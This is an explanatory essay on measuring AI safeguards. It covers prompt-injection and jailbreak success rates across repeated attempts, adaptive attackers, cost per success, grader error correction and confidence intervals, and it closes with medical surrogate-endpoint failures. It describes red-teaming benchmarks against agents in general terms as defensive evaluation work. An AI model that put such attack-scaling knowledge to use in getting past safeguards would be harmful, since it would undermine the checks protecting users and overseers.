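The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent of each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

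1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Suppose a safeguard cuts the success rate per attempt from 5% to 0.5%, a 90% relative reduction. The formula gives these rates for different numbers of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points | 90% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 4.9% | 35.2 points | 88% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.4% | 60.0 points | 60% |
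| 1,000 | about 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 points | 0.7% |

All four rows describe the same safeguard. It seems nearly useless at 1,000 attempts, but it stops the same share of individual attempts in every row. With the safeguard, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. An even chance, for example, takes 139 attempts instead of 14. Whether that is enough protection depends on whether the attacker can make 139 attempts.

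When an attacker tries many targets once each, the per-attempt success rate determines the expected number of victims. A single prompt injection on a public web page can reach every AI agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it once, the attacker can expect to hijack 500 of them at a 5% success rate and 50 at 0.5%, so the 90% reduction in the rate also reduces expected victims by 90%. Reporting only the per-attempt rate is enough for this threat, but it can be badly misleading when an attacker keeps returning to one target.

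### Why real targets hold out longer than the formula predicts

Developers have tested some models with several different numbers of attempts, and the results can be used to check the formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a Gray Swan benchmark that measures attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan took the attacks from an online arena where thousands of expert testers try to break leading models, and kept those that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5.

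The table compares these and some later results with what the formula predicts from the per-attempt rate. All rows but one show results without added safeguards, and the Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 results are with thinking on.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
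| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | about 100% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The prediction is too high in every row, and in most rows by a wide margin, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. An average success rate of 4.7% per attempt could mean that about one attack in 21 succeeds on every scenario, or that attacks succeed often on some scenarios and almost never on others. In the second case, many successes are on scenarios the attacker has already broken, so they don't add to the count, and the hard scenarios stay unbroken even after enough attempts that the average would predict a success.

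A simple version of this idea fits the Opus 4.5 figures surprisingly well. If attacks never succeed against 37% of targets, and each attempt against the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the success rates are 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Other mixtures of easy and hard targets would fit these three numbers about as well, so the fit doesn't show that 37% of targets are immune, and a better attack might succeed against them.

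The computer-use results for Opus 5 are more direct evidence. The test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, so a success rate of 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 2,600 attempts, so the 0.54% average is not the rate for any single scenario.

The formula can also give too low a result if an attacker learns from failures, because the chance of success then rises above that of the first attempt. In the results above, differences between targets outweigh any such learning, but they may not always do so. A developer who wants to make a claim about 100 attempts therefore has to measure 100 attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic publishes results by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta do not report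 how success grows with repeated attempts.

### How the budget changes the apparent effect of real safeguards

In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate on a single attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%, a relative reduction of 46%. They cut the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of 27%. The absolute reduction, however, grew from about 8 percentage points to more than 21.

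The percentages at 200 attempts also look more precise than they are. Each one Anthropic reports for this test is a whole number of fourteenths, which suggests it used 14 scenarios here too. The fall from 78.6% to 57.1% would then mean that attacks succeeded in 8 scenarios instead of 11.

A safeguard can even seem to lower the success rate per attempt while raising the share of scenarios broken at least once. In the coding test of Mythos 5, the probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. In an older computer-use test of Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, safeguards cut success on one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but success within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, which is probably one extra scenario. Changes this small may well be chance, but the fall in the per-attempt rate doesn't show that these safeguards would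 have stopped a persistent attacker.

A comparison can be valid even if attackers get more attempts on one side than the other. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which replaced the older one in Anthropic's reports, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. One attempt on Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. Comparing those two rates favours Sol, because extra attempts could only raise its rate, so the unequal budgets can't explain why Sol did worse. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the unequal budgets favoured the method that won.

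A comparison can also go wrong when the number of attempts and the name of the benchmark both match. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts on the older Gray Swan benchmark, compared with the 63% in The Decoder. The 63% may include jailbreaks and direct manipulation by the user, because Anthropic originally published one chart that included those attacks and another for hidden instructions only, and The Decoder does not specify which it used. The system card covers hidden instructions only. Gray Swan and Anthropic had also corrected grading errors by the time it was published, which may explain some of the difference. Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% without extended thinking, which is 77% lower than the 63% but only about 10% lower than the 16.5%. With extended thinking, its rate was 21.7%, higher than the 16.5% for Opus 4.5.

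### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a large number of attempts means little if the attacks are old. Many benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers can train new models to resist those attacks, or tune a filter to catch them, and the success rate will fall even if a slightly different attack would still work. A real attacker whose first attack fails will change it. The fixed set therefore measures resistance to old attacks, but readers usually want to know about resistance to the attacks that people will try next. Anthropic warns in several of its system cards that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security" for this reason.

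Results on the computer-use test depended heavily on the attacker. In November 2025, no attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in any scenario within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of its automated attacker. Against the same model, again with extended thinking and without safeguards, it succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The earlier attacker was also adaptive, so a test with an adaptive attacker can still give an unrealistic result if the attacker is weak.

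An attack success rate also depends on which models the attacker practised on. Anthropic notes that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the newer Gray Swan benchmark are not directly comparable with the others, because the competition that produced the attacks had included that model. In the coding test of Opus 5, the attacker practised on a set of previous models and then used those attacks on the new ones. If the previous models included Opus 4.8, part of the fall from 7.03% of attempts for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 comes from the attacker having practised on Opus 4.8 but not on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably succeed more often.

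Adaptive tests can also overstate the risk, because they give attackers advantages that few real attackers have. Anthropic points out that its attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the system's details and risks detection with each further attempt. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, the model could always find the hidden instruction and the tasks were simplified. Anthropic expects success rates in real use to be lower. That seems likely for most attackers, but the measured rate isn't an upper limit, as the stronger attacker showed with Opus 4.5.

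### What a success costs

If the concern is an attacker who keeps trying, the cost of each attempt may matter more than the number of attempts. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes or, equivalently, the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

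Irregular gives two examples from its tests of a leading model. In one, the model had to exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so a success cost about $224. In the other, it had to move through a network and exploit a known vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so a success cost about $965. The task with the lower success rate cost less per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved when the chance of success is small but the resulting cost is manageable.

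Irregular proposed measuring the expected cost of a success in tests of what a model can do, where a success means that the AI completed an attack. Evaluators can also apply this measure to safeguards. If an attempt costs $1, a safeguard that cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the expected cost from $20 to $200, and this tenfold increase doesn't depend on an attempt budget that the evaluator picked. The measure can also capture the effect of banning accounts after suspicious requests, which may make every attempt more expensive without changing the success rate.

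But costs are harder to measure than rates. They differ between attackers, since one with good tools pays less per attempt than the evaluator did and a beginner may pay more. They also change over time. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, so does an attack that relies on it, which would cancel the effect of the safeguard in the example. Irregular therefore suggests repeating tests regularly, or reporting the amount of text processed as well as the dollar cost.

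The measure best suits attackers with limited money who try many systems, can retry freely and face few consequences when they fail. A state agency that wants to break into one well-guarded system may have plenty of money but only a few attempts before somebody notices. For that attacker, the chance of success in the first few attempts is more informative than the average price.

The expected cost per success is misleading when targets differ, as the formula was. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded once per 187 attempts on average, but about once per 13 attempts in the weak scenario and never in 200 attempts at each of the others. A cost based on the average would be too high for the weak scenario and possibly far too low for the others. When no attack succeeds, the expected cost can't be calculated, and the evaluator should report how much was spent before giving up. Irregular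 notes that a complex task still unsolved after $10,000 means something very different from one abandoned after $2.

### Red teaming without a rate

Attack success rates often come from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming was traditionally a way to learn how a system fails, not to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say they don't object to this use. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, and it may reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. The developer can often fix the flaw without knowing how common it is. It helps here if testers keep changing their methods and follow up whatever looks promising, but the same habits would ruin a measurement.

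This is a good reason to do red teaming even when it can't produce a valid rate, but it doesn't justify reporting a percentage afterwards. Suppose testers report 20 successful attacks, the developer changes the model, and none of the 20 works any more. The developer has fixed 20 attacks, which is worth reporting. Attack success would have fallen by 100% only if attackers wanted just those 20 things and never tried anything new.

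## Correct for grader error and small numbers

A grader that mistakes 2% of harmless answers for harmful ones will report a failure rate of about 2% for a system that never fails. If a safeguard has brought the true rate down to 1%, most of the reported failures may be grading mistakes. Chance also matters most when a safeguard works well, because few failures remain. Evaluators can correct for grading mistakes if they know how often these happen, but they can only state how much chance might have changed the result.

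### What grading mistakes do to a reduction

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures.

Call the true failure rate θ. Real failures make up a share θ of all answers, and the grader catches a fraction TPR of them. Acceptable answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. The expected observed rate is the sum of the two:

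observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Suppose a safeguard cuts failures from 10% to 1%, and the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. The observed baseline rate is 9% + 1.8% = 10.8%, and the observed residual rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. A true relative reduction of 90% therefore appears as 73%. False positives add almost the same amount to both rates, but they make up a sixth of the observed baseline and more than two-thirds of the observed residual. Missed failures alone would not change the relative reduction, because they shrink both rates by the same proportion.

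Grader error distorts the absolute reduction less than the relative one. Subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels most of the false positives and leaves the true absolute reduction multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example, a true reduction of 9 points is observed as 0.88 × 9 = 7.9 points, and the factor of 0.88 would be the same for any baseline.

### How accurate graders are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels. In one of its two datasets, humans had labelled 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, and none of the answers were outright refusals. The best grader, JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each, was 95.2% accurate. The grader from JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7%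 of the answers it flagged as successful had been labelled that way by humans.

Mu's figures are enough to calculate both error rates for these two graders. The table shows the results each grader would give for the same fall from 10% to 1%.

| Grader | TPR | FPR | Observed baseline | Observed residual | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 73% |
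| JADES | 0.92 | 0.039 | 12.7% | 4.8% | 62% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.75 | 0.117 | 18.0% | 12.3% | 32% |

An ordinary test contains many refusals, which should be easier to grade, so the table may exaggerate the problem. But on Mu's other dataset, which does include refusals, JADES had a higher FPR of 5.8%. The human labels are also imperfect, and each dataset came from researchers who had designed one of the six graders.

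Graders can also miss nearly all the compliant answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models graded the same sets of 900 answers to jailbreak prompts as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. On one set, the share graded as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another, a small Llama model found no compliance, yet it agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the answers. That agreement means little, because the reference grader had classed 71.6% of the answers as refusals, so a grader that always chose "refusal" would have agreed almost as often.

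The small graders mostly moved compliant answers into the "evasive" category. Their instructions defined evasion partly by style, such as fiction or an educational overview, and many jailbreaks ask for harmful content in those styles. Bin Safi doesn't treat any set of labels as the truth, but human annotators found even more compliance than the reference grader (27.1% against 16.5% on one set), which makes the lowest counts hard to believe. A developer who used the small Llama model as a grader could have reported zero successful attacks for a model with no effective protection. Reporting the number of answers under each label takes little work and would have warned readers, because the zero would have appeared beside 180 evasions.

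*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety graders with human labels and found that they performed close to chance. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was right on as few as 45% of one model's answers, although Mu measured its accuracy at 88.3%. The gap probably comes from the choice of answers. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, and the researchers then balanced harmful and harmless ones. This selection removed the easy refusals and left only harmless answers that one grader had already misjudged. The low accuracy is therefore not an estimate for a whole test, but it does mean that a grader's published error rate depends on the answers used to measure it.

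False positives also accumulate when an attacker gets many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, 100 failed attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined the Best-of-N attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

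### Recovering the true rates

Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the example, (10.8% − 2%) / 0.88 gives back 10%, and (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88 gives back 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it for language-model graders and estimating both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that humans have also labelled.

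*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, the grader flags real failures no more often than acceptable answers, and no correction can recover the true rate. If they are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the other numbers.

Even a good grader can be too imprecise for measuring a rare failure. Suppose humans label 200 acceptable answers and the grader wrongly flags four of them. The estimated FPR is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. If the true FPR is 0.5%, the observed rates of 10.8% and 2.9% imply a true reduction of about 77%. If it is 5%, the corrected residual rate is negative, which is treated as zero and gives a reduction of 100%. The corrected figure therefore needs an interval that includes this uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues provide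 a formula for one. The formula also implies that when failures are rare, humans should label almost only acceptable answers, because uncertainty about the FPR then matters far more than uncertainty about the TPR.

It may be easier to have people check every flagged answer. With 10,000 answers in each condition, the example grader flags about 1,080 without the safeguard and 288 with it. Removing the false positives leaves 900 and 90 real failures. The grader still misses a tenth of the real failures in each condition, but because that share is the same in both, the relative reduction is the correct 90%.

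Checking only the baseline answers would not be enough, because 83% of flagged answers are real failures at baseline, compared with 31% once the safeguard is on. Multiplying both observed rates by 83% would leave the apparent reduction at 73%.

### When the safeguard changes the grader's mistakes

These corrections assume that the grader makes each kind of mistake equally often with and without the safeguard. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if, for instance, the grader's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on one system but 0.90 and 0.30 on the other. If the score were 0.60 before a safeguard and 0.46 after it, a developer would report a relative reduction of 23% and an absolute reduction of 14 points, although nothing had improved.

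A safeguard can easily cause such a change, because it often alters how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. A safeguard that teaches a model to apologise before complying could therefore lower the measured failure rate without making the answers less harmful. Graders can also overstate harm. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 that two graders often mistook for harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

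Correcting both conditions with one shared pair of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated a comparison of two models in which TPR − FPR was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction produced a larger bias than the raw scores. In a test on real biology questions, it ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. For one grader in that test, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. A developer should have humans label answers from both conditions, without telling them which answers came from the safeguarded system, and estimate the error rates separately for each condition.

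### False alarms when failures are rare

Developers also run detectors on real traffic, where harmful messages are much rarer than in tests. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. Out of a million messages, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged messages are harmful, although the detector classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly.

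The number of alarms is a poor measure of a safeguard's effect here. If a safeguard removed 90% of the harmful messages, the detector would flag 9 real ones instead of 90, but the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Total alarms would fall by only 7%, from about 1,090 to 1,009.

Reviewers could read all 1,090 alarms and discard the false ones. Finding the misses is much harder, because the almost one million messages that the detector passed include only 10 harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 of these messages would probably contain none. Sensitivity therefore usually has to be measured on test examples, which may be easier to detect than real harmful messages. It also has to be measured at a realistic false positive rate, since a detector that catches 90% of harmful messages but flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million messages.

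### How much could be chance

Even with perfect grading, a second run of the same test would give somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would include the true value.

Suppose 8 of 1,000 attempts succeed without a safeguard and 2 of 1,000 with it. The risk ratio is 0.25, a relative reduction of 75%. The usual approximation works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

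√(1/8 − 1/1,000 + 1/2 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.79.

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 4.7. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.05 (0.25 / 4.7) to 1.17 (0.25 × 4.7), so the result is compatible with anything from a 95% fall in successful attacks to a 17% rise.

The absolute reduction is 0.6 percentage points, with an approximate interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.02 points. The number needed to treat is 167, but it could be as low as about 80, or the safeguard might prevent nothing.

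The width of the relative interval depends almost entirely on the number of successes. If the same 8 and 2 successes had come from a million attempts each, the relative interval would hardly change, but the absolute interval would be a thousand times narrower. With 80 and 20 successes in 10,000 attempts each, the relative reduction would still be 75%, but its interval would run from 59% to 85%.

### When no attack succeeds

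When there are zero failures, the risk ratio's standard error can't be calculated because its formula divides by zero. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

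The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample of those the model will face, the 95% upper limit on the share in which an attack would succeed is about 3/129, or 2.3%. If the grader missed one successful attack in ten, the limit would rise to about 2.6%.

The zero result applies only with auto mode on. Anthropic reports that without safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.70% with extended thinking and 4.30% without it. 3.70% of 129 scenarios is not a whole number, so the rate is presumably a share of attempts, and subtracting the 2.3% limit from it would mix attempts with scenarios.

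The random-sampling condition is also doubtful, because evaluators wrote or selected the scenarios. The 2.3% limit accounts only for chance in which scenarios were chosen, and a stronger attacker could push the rate above it.

### Attempts that resemble each other

All of these intervals assume independent trials, but attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent makes the result look far more precise than it is. If the attacker had made ten attempts in each of the 129 browser scenarios, the rule of three applied to 1,290 attempts would give an upper limit of 0.23%. But if some scenarios are vulnerable and others are not, repeating the attack in the same 129 adds little evidence about new ones.

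In the computer-use test of Opus 5, all the attacker's successes came from one of 14 scenarios. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.9% for the success rate. Counting scenarios instead gives 1 success in 14 and an interval of 0.2% to 34%.

A common formula for the effective number of independent trials is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number per scenario, and *r* measures how alike attempts in the same scenario are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Anthropic's November 2025 browser tests used 100 attempts per environment, so the roughly 2,500 attempts behind each Opus 4.5 rate probably came from only a few dozen environments. Even a modest *r* of 0.1 would make those attempts equivalent to about 229 independent ones. The fall from 8.0% to 1.4% would still be larger than chance could easily explain,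 but the confidence interval around the 1.4% would run from roughly zero to 3%. The Mount Sinai reminder study has the same structure, with many answers to each of its 601 cases.

Evaluators can avoid guessing *r* by using a cluster bootstrap. They repeatedly draw scenarios at random, with replacement, keep all the attempts in each, and recalculate the result. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated results. When both conditions use the same scenarios, evaluators should keep the attempts from both conditions for each scenario they draw, so that easy and hard scenarios affect both rates alike.

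*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this method with the correction for grading mistakes. The study used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers resampled 82 scientific papers, varied the grader's estimated error rates to reflect the size of the calibration set, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. A safety evaluator could do the same with scenarios in place of papers. With only 14 scenarios, even the resulting interval would be unreliable, and adding scenarios would help much more than adding attempts.

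## Test whether a proxy predicts the outcome, as medicine does

An accurate failure rate can still predict harm poorly. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths or fractures takes years and may need thousands of patients, so many trials measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as a blood test or a scan. Some surrogates have predicted benefits well, but others have made harmful drugs look effective, and researchers have developed methods to test which ones are reliable.

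### The drugs that stopped irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular arrhythmias, which are extra, irregular beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the arrhythmias well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took these drugs in the United States, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

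The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and heart recordings showed that one of the three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients entered the main comparison, so the treatment had already worked for everyone in it as measured by the proxy, arrhythmia suppression. The investigators randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo.

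The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs therefore multiplied the risk of death by 2.4 and caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. According to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, a second trial, which tested moricizine, also stopped early because deaths had risen.

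*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the drug companies' earlier records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and contained no indication of such a serious effect. Some heart patients die whatever treatment they get, so extra deaths are hard to notice without a placebo group.

A small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, did show a sign of trouble. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. But in the sixth week, only 8% of the lorcainide patients had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% of the placebo patients, and the investigators concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia. Those percentages cover only the patients who were alive and still in the study, 24 on lorcainide and 34 on placebo. If the patients with the worst arrhythmias were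 the ones who died, their deaths lowered the rate of severe arrhythmias measured in the lorcainide group.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He then turned this into conditions that researchers can check. Call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*, and read the vertical bar as "given". For a yes-or-no outcome such as death within a year, the two main conditions are

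P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).

Under the first condition, patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk whichever treatment they received, so the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on risk. The second condition requires risk to vary with the surrogate. Prentice's own version uses death rates over time and the full history of the surrogate. It also excludes changes in the surrogate that cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

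A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only the second condition. Suppose 2% of untreated patients with few irregular beats die within a year, compared with 8% of those with many. A drug raises the share of patients with few irregular beats from 20% to 80%. If the first condition holds, the death rate falls from 6.8% (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 8%) to 3.2% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8%).

Now suppose that the drug also damages the heart, adding 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. Among treated patients, 7% of those with few irregular beats die, and 13% of those with many. The drug still reduces irregular beats, and patients with fewer of them still have a death rate 6 points lower, as before, but the drug raises the overall death rate from 6.8% to 8.2%.

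Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) defines it as occurring when a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the final outcome, yet the treatment makes the final outcome worse. A direct harmful effect of the treatment, as in the example, can cause this.

Correlation can also mislead when a third factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. A badly damaged heart may produce irregular beats and be more likely to fail. Patients with irregular beats would then die more often, even if suppressing the beats did nothing for survival. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they know about.

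In a trial of the drug epoetin in patients with kidney failure, a prediction based on correlation was badly wrong. Thomas Fleming described the trial in a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). These patients have too few red blood cells, and epoetin raises their haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up. Within both the standard-dose and high-dose groups, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so Fleming says one would have expected it to reduce deaths by at least 25%. Deaths instead rose by 30%, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

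The first condition in Prentice's definition refers to particular treatments, so a measurement can be a surrogate for a disease only when comparing those treatments. Smoking histories might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of education programmes, which work by getting people to smoke less. They would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent lung cancer regardless of how much people smoke.

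The first condition is hard to meet even when the surrogate seems close to the outcome. Prentice considers using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the remaining cancers carry almost no risk of death, or screening could save lives among women whose cancer isn't classed as advanced. But broadening the definition makes it harder to meet a second requirement, that women with advanced cancer have the same risk of death whether or not they went to screening.

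*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists four tests that researchers often use to check Prentice's criteria. The treatment must significantly improve both the outcome and the surrogate, the surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being significant after adjustment for the surrogate. The last test is weak because an effect can lose significance simply because the trial is small. The tests also require a trial that has already shown a benefit in the outcome, and a surrogate is meant to make such a trial unnecessary. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) credits Prentice with focusing attention on formal validation, but suggests that his definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding a good surrogate.

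### Why surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets distinguish four reasons for failure according to how the disease and the treatment cause the outcome.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path. Fleming's example in the Institute of Medicine report is mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Pregnant women with higher counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, are much less likely to infect their babies. But raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count is not part of the mechanism.

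A disease can also cause harm by several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that the surrogate measures. Fleming discusses vancomycin-resistant enterococci, bacteria that live in the gut and can cause dangerous blood infections. A trial that counted blood infections would need over 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to measure whether an antibiotic cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. But the bacteria can also live on the skin, so a patient with a clear gut could still get a blood infection from bacteria on the skin.

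A surrogate can also miss a real benefit if the treatment works in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, often life-threatening infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers planned a short trial to see whether interferon-gamma helped the cells kill bacteria in laboratory tests, then changed the design to count infections too. Interferon cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures. With the original design, the researchers would have discarded an effective drug.

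Finally, a treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. Sodium fluoride increases bone mass, and doctors used it widely against osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it for that use. In a four-year trial with 202 women, it raised the bone density of the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo. They also had somewhat more spinal fractures (163 compared with 136). The investigators concluded that the new bone was brittle.

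Such side effects can also cancel a real benefit. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and early drugs to lower cholesterol. On average, the treatments reduced cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. They also increased deaths from other causes by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%.

Fleming and DeMets think unintended effects are usually the most plausible explanation for a failure, but they admit they can only speculate about why most failures happened, even in retrospect. The table gives some of their other examples, in which several of the four explanations are possible.

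| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine for an irregular heart rhythm | Normal rhythm after a year in 50% of patients instead of 25% | Deaths rose from 0.8% to 2.9% |
| Milrinone for heart failure | The heart pumped more blood and patients could exercise more | 29% died, compared with 23% on placebo |
| Leucovorin added to fluorouracil for advanced colorectal cancer | Tumours shrank in 23% of patients instead of 11% | Almost no difference in survival |
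| Immediate instead of deferred zidovudine for HIV | CD4 counts were higher by 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre | 95 deaths, compared with 76 |

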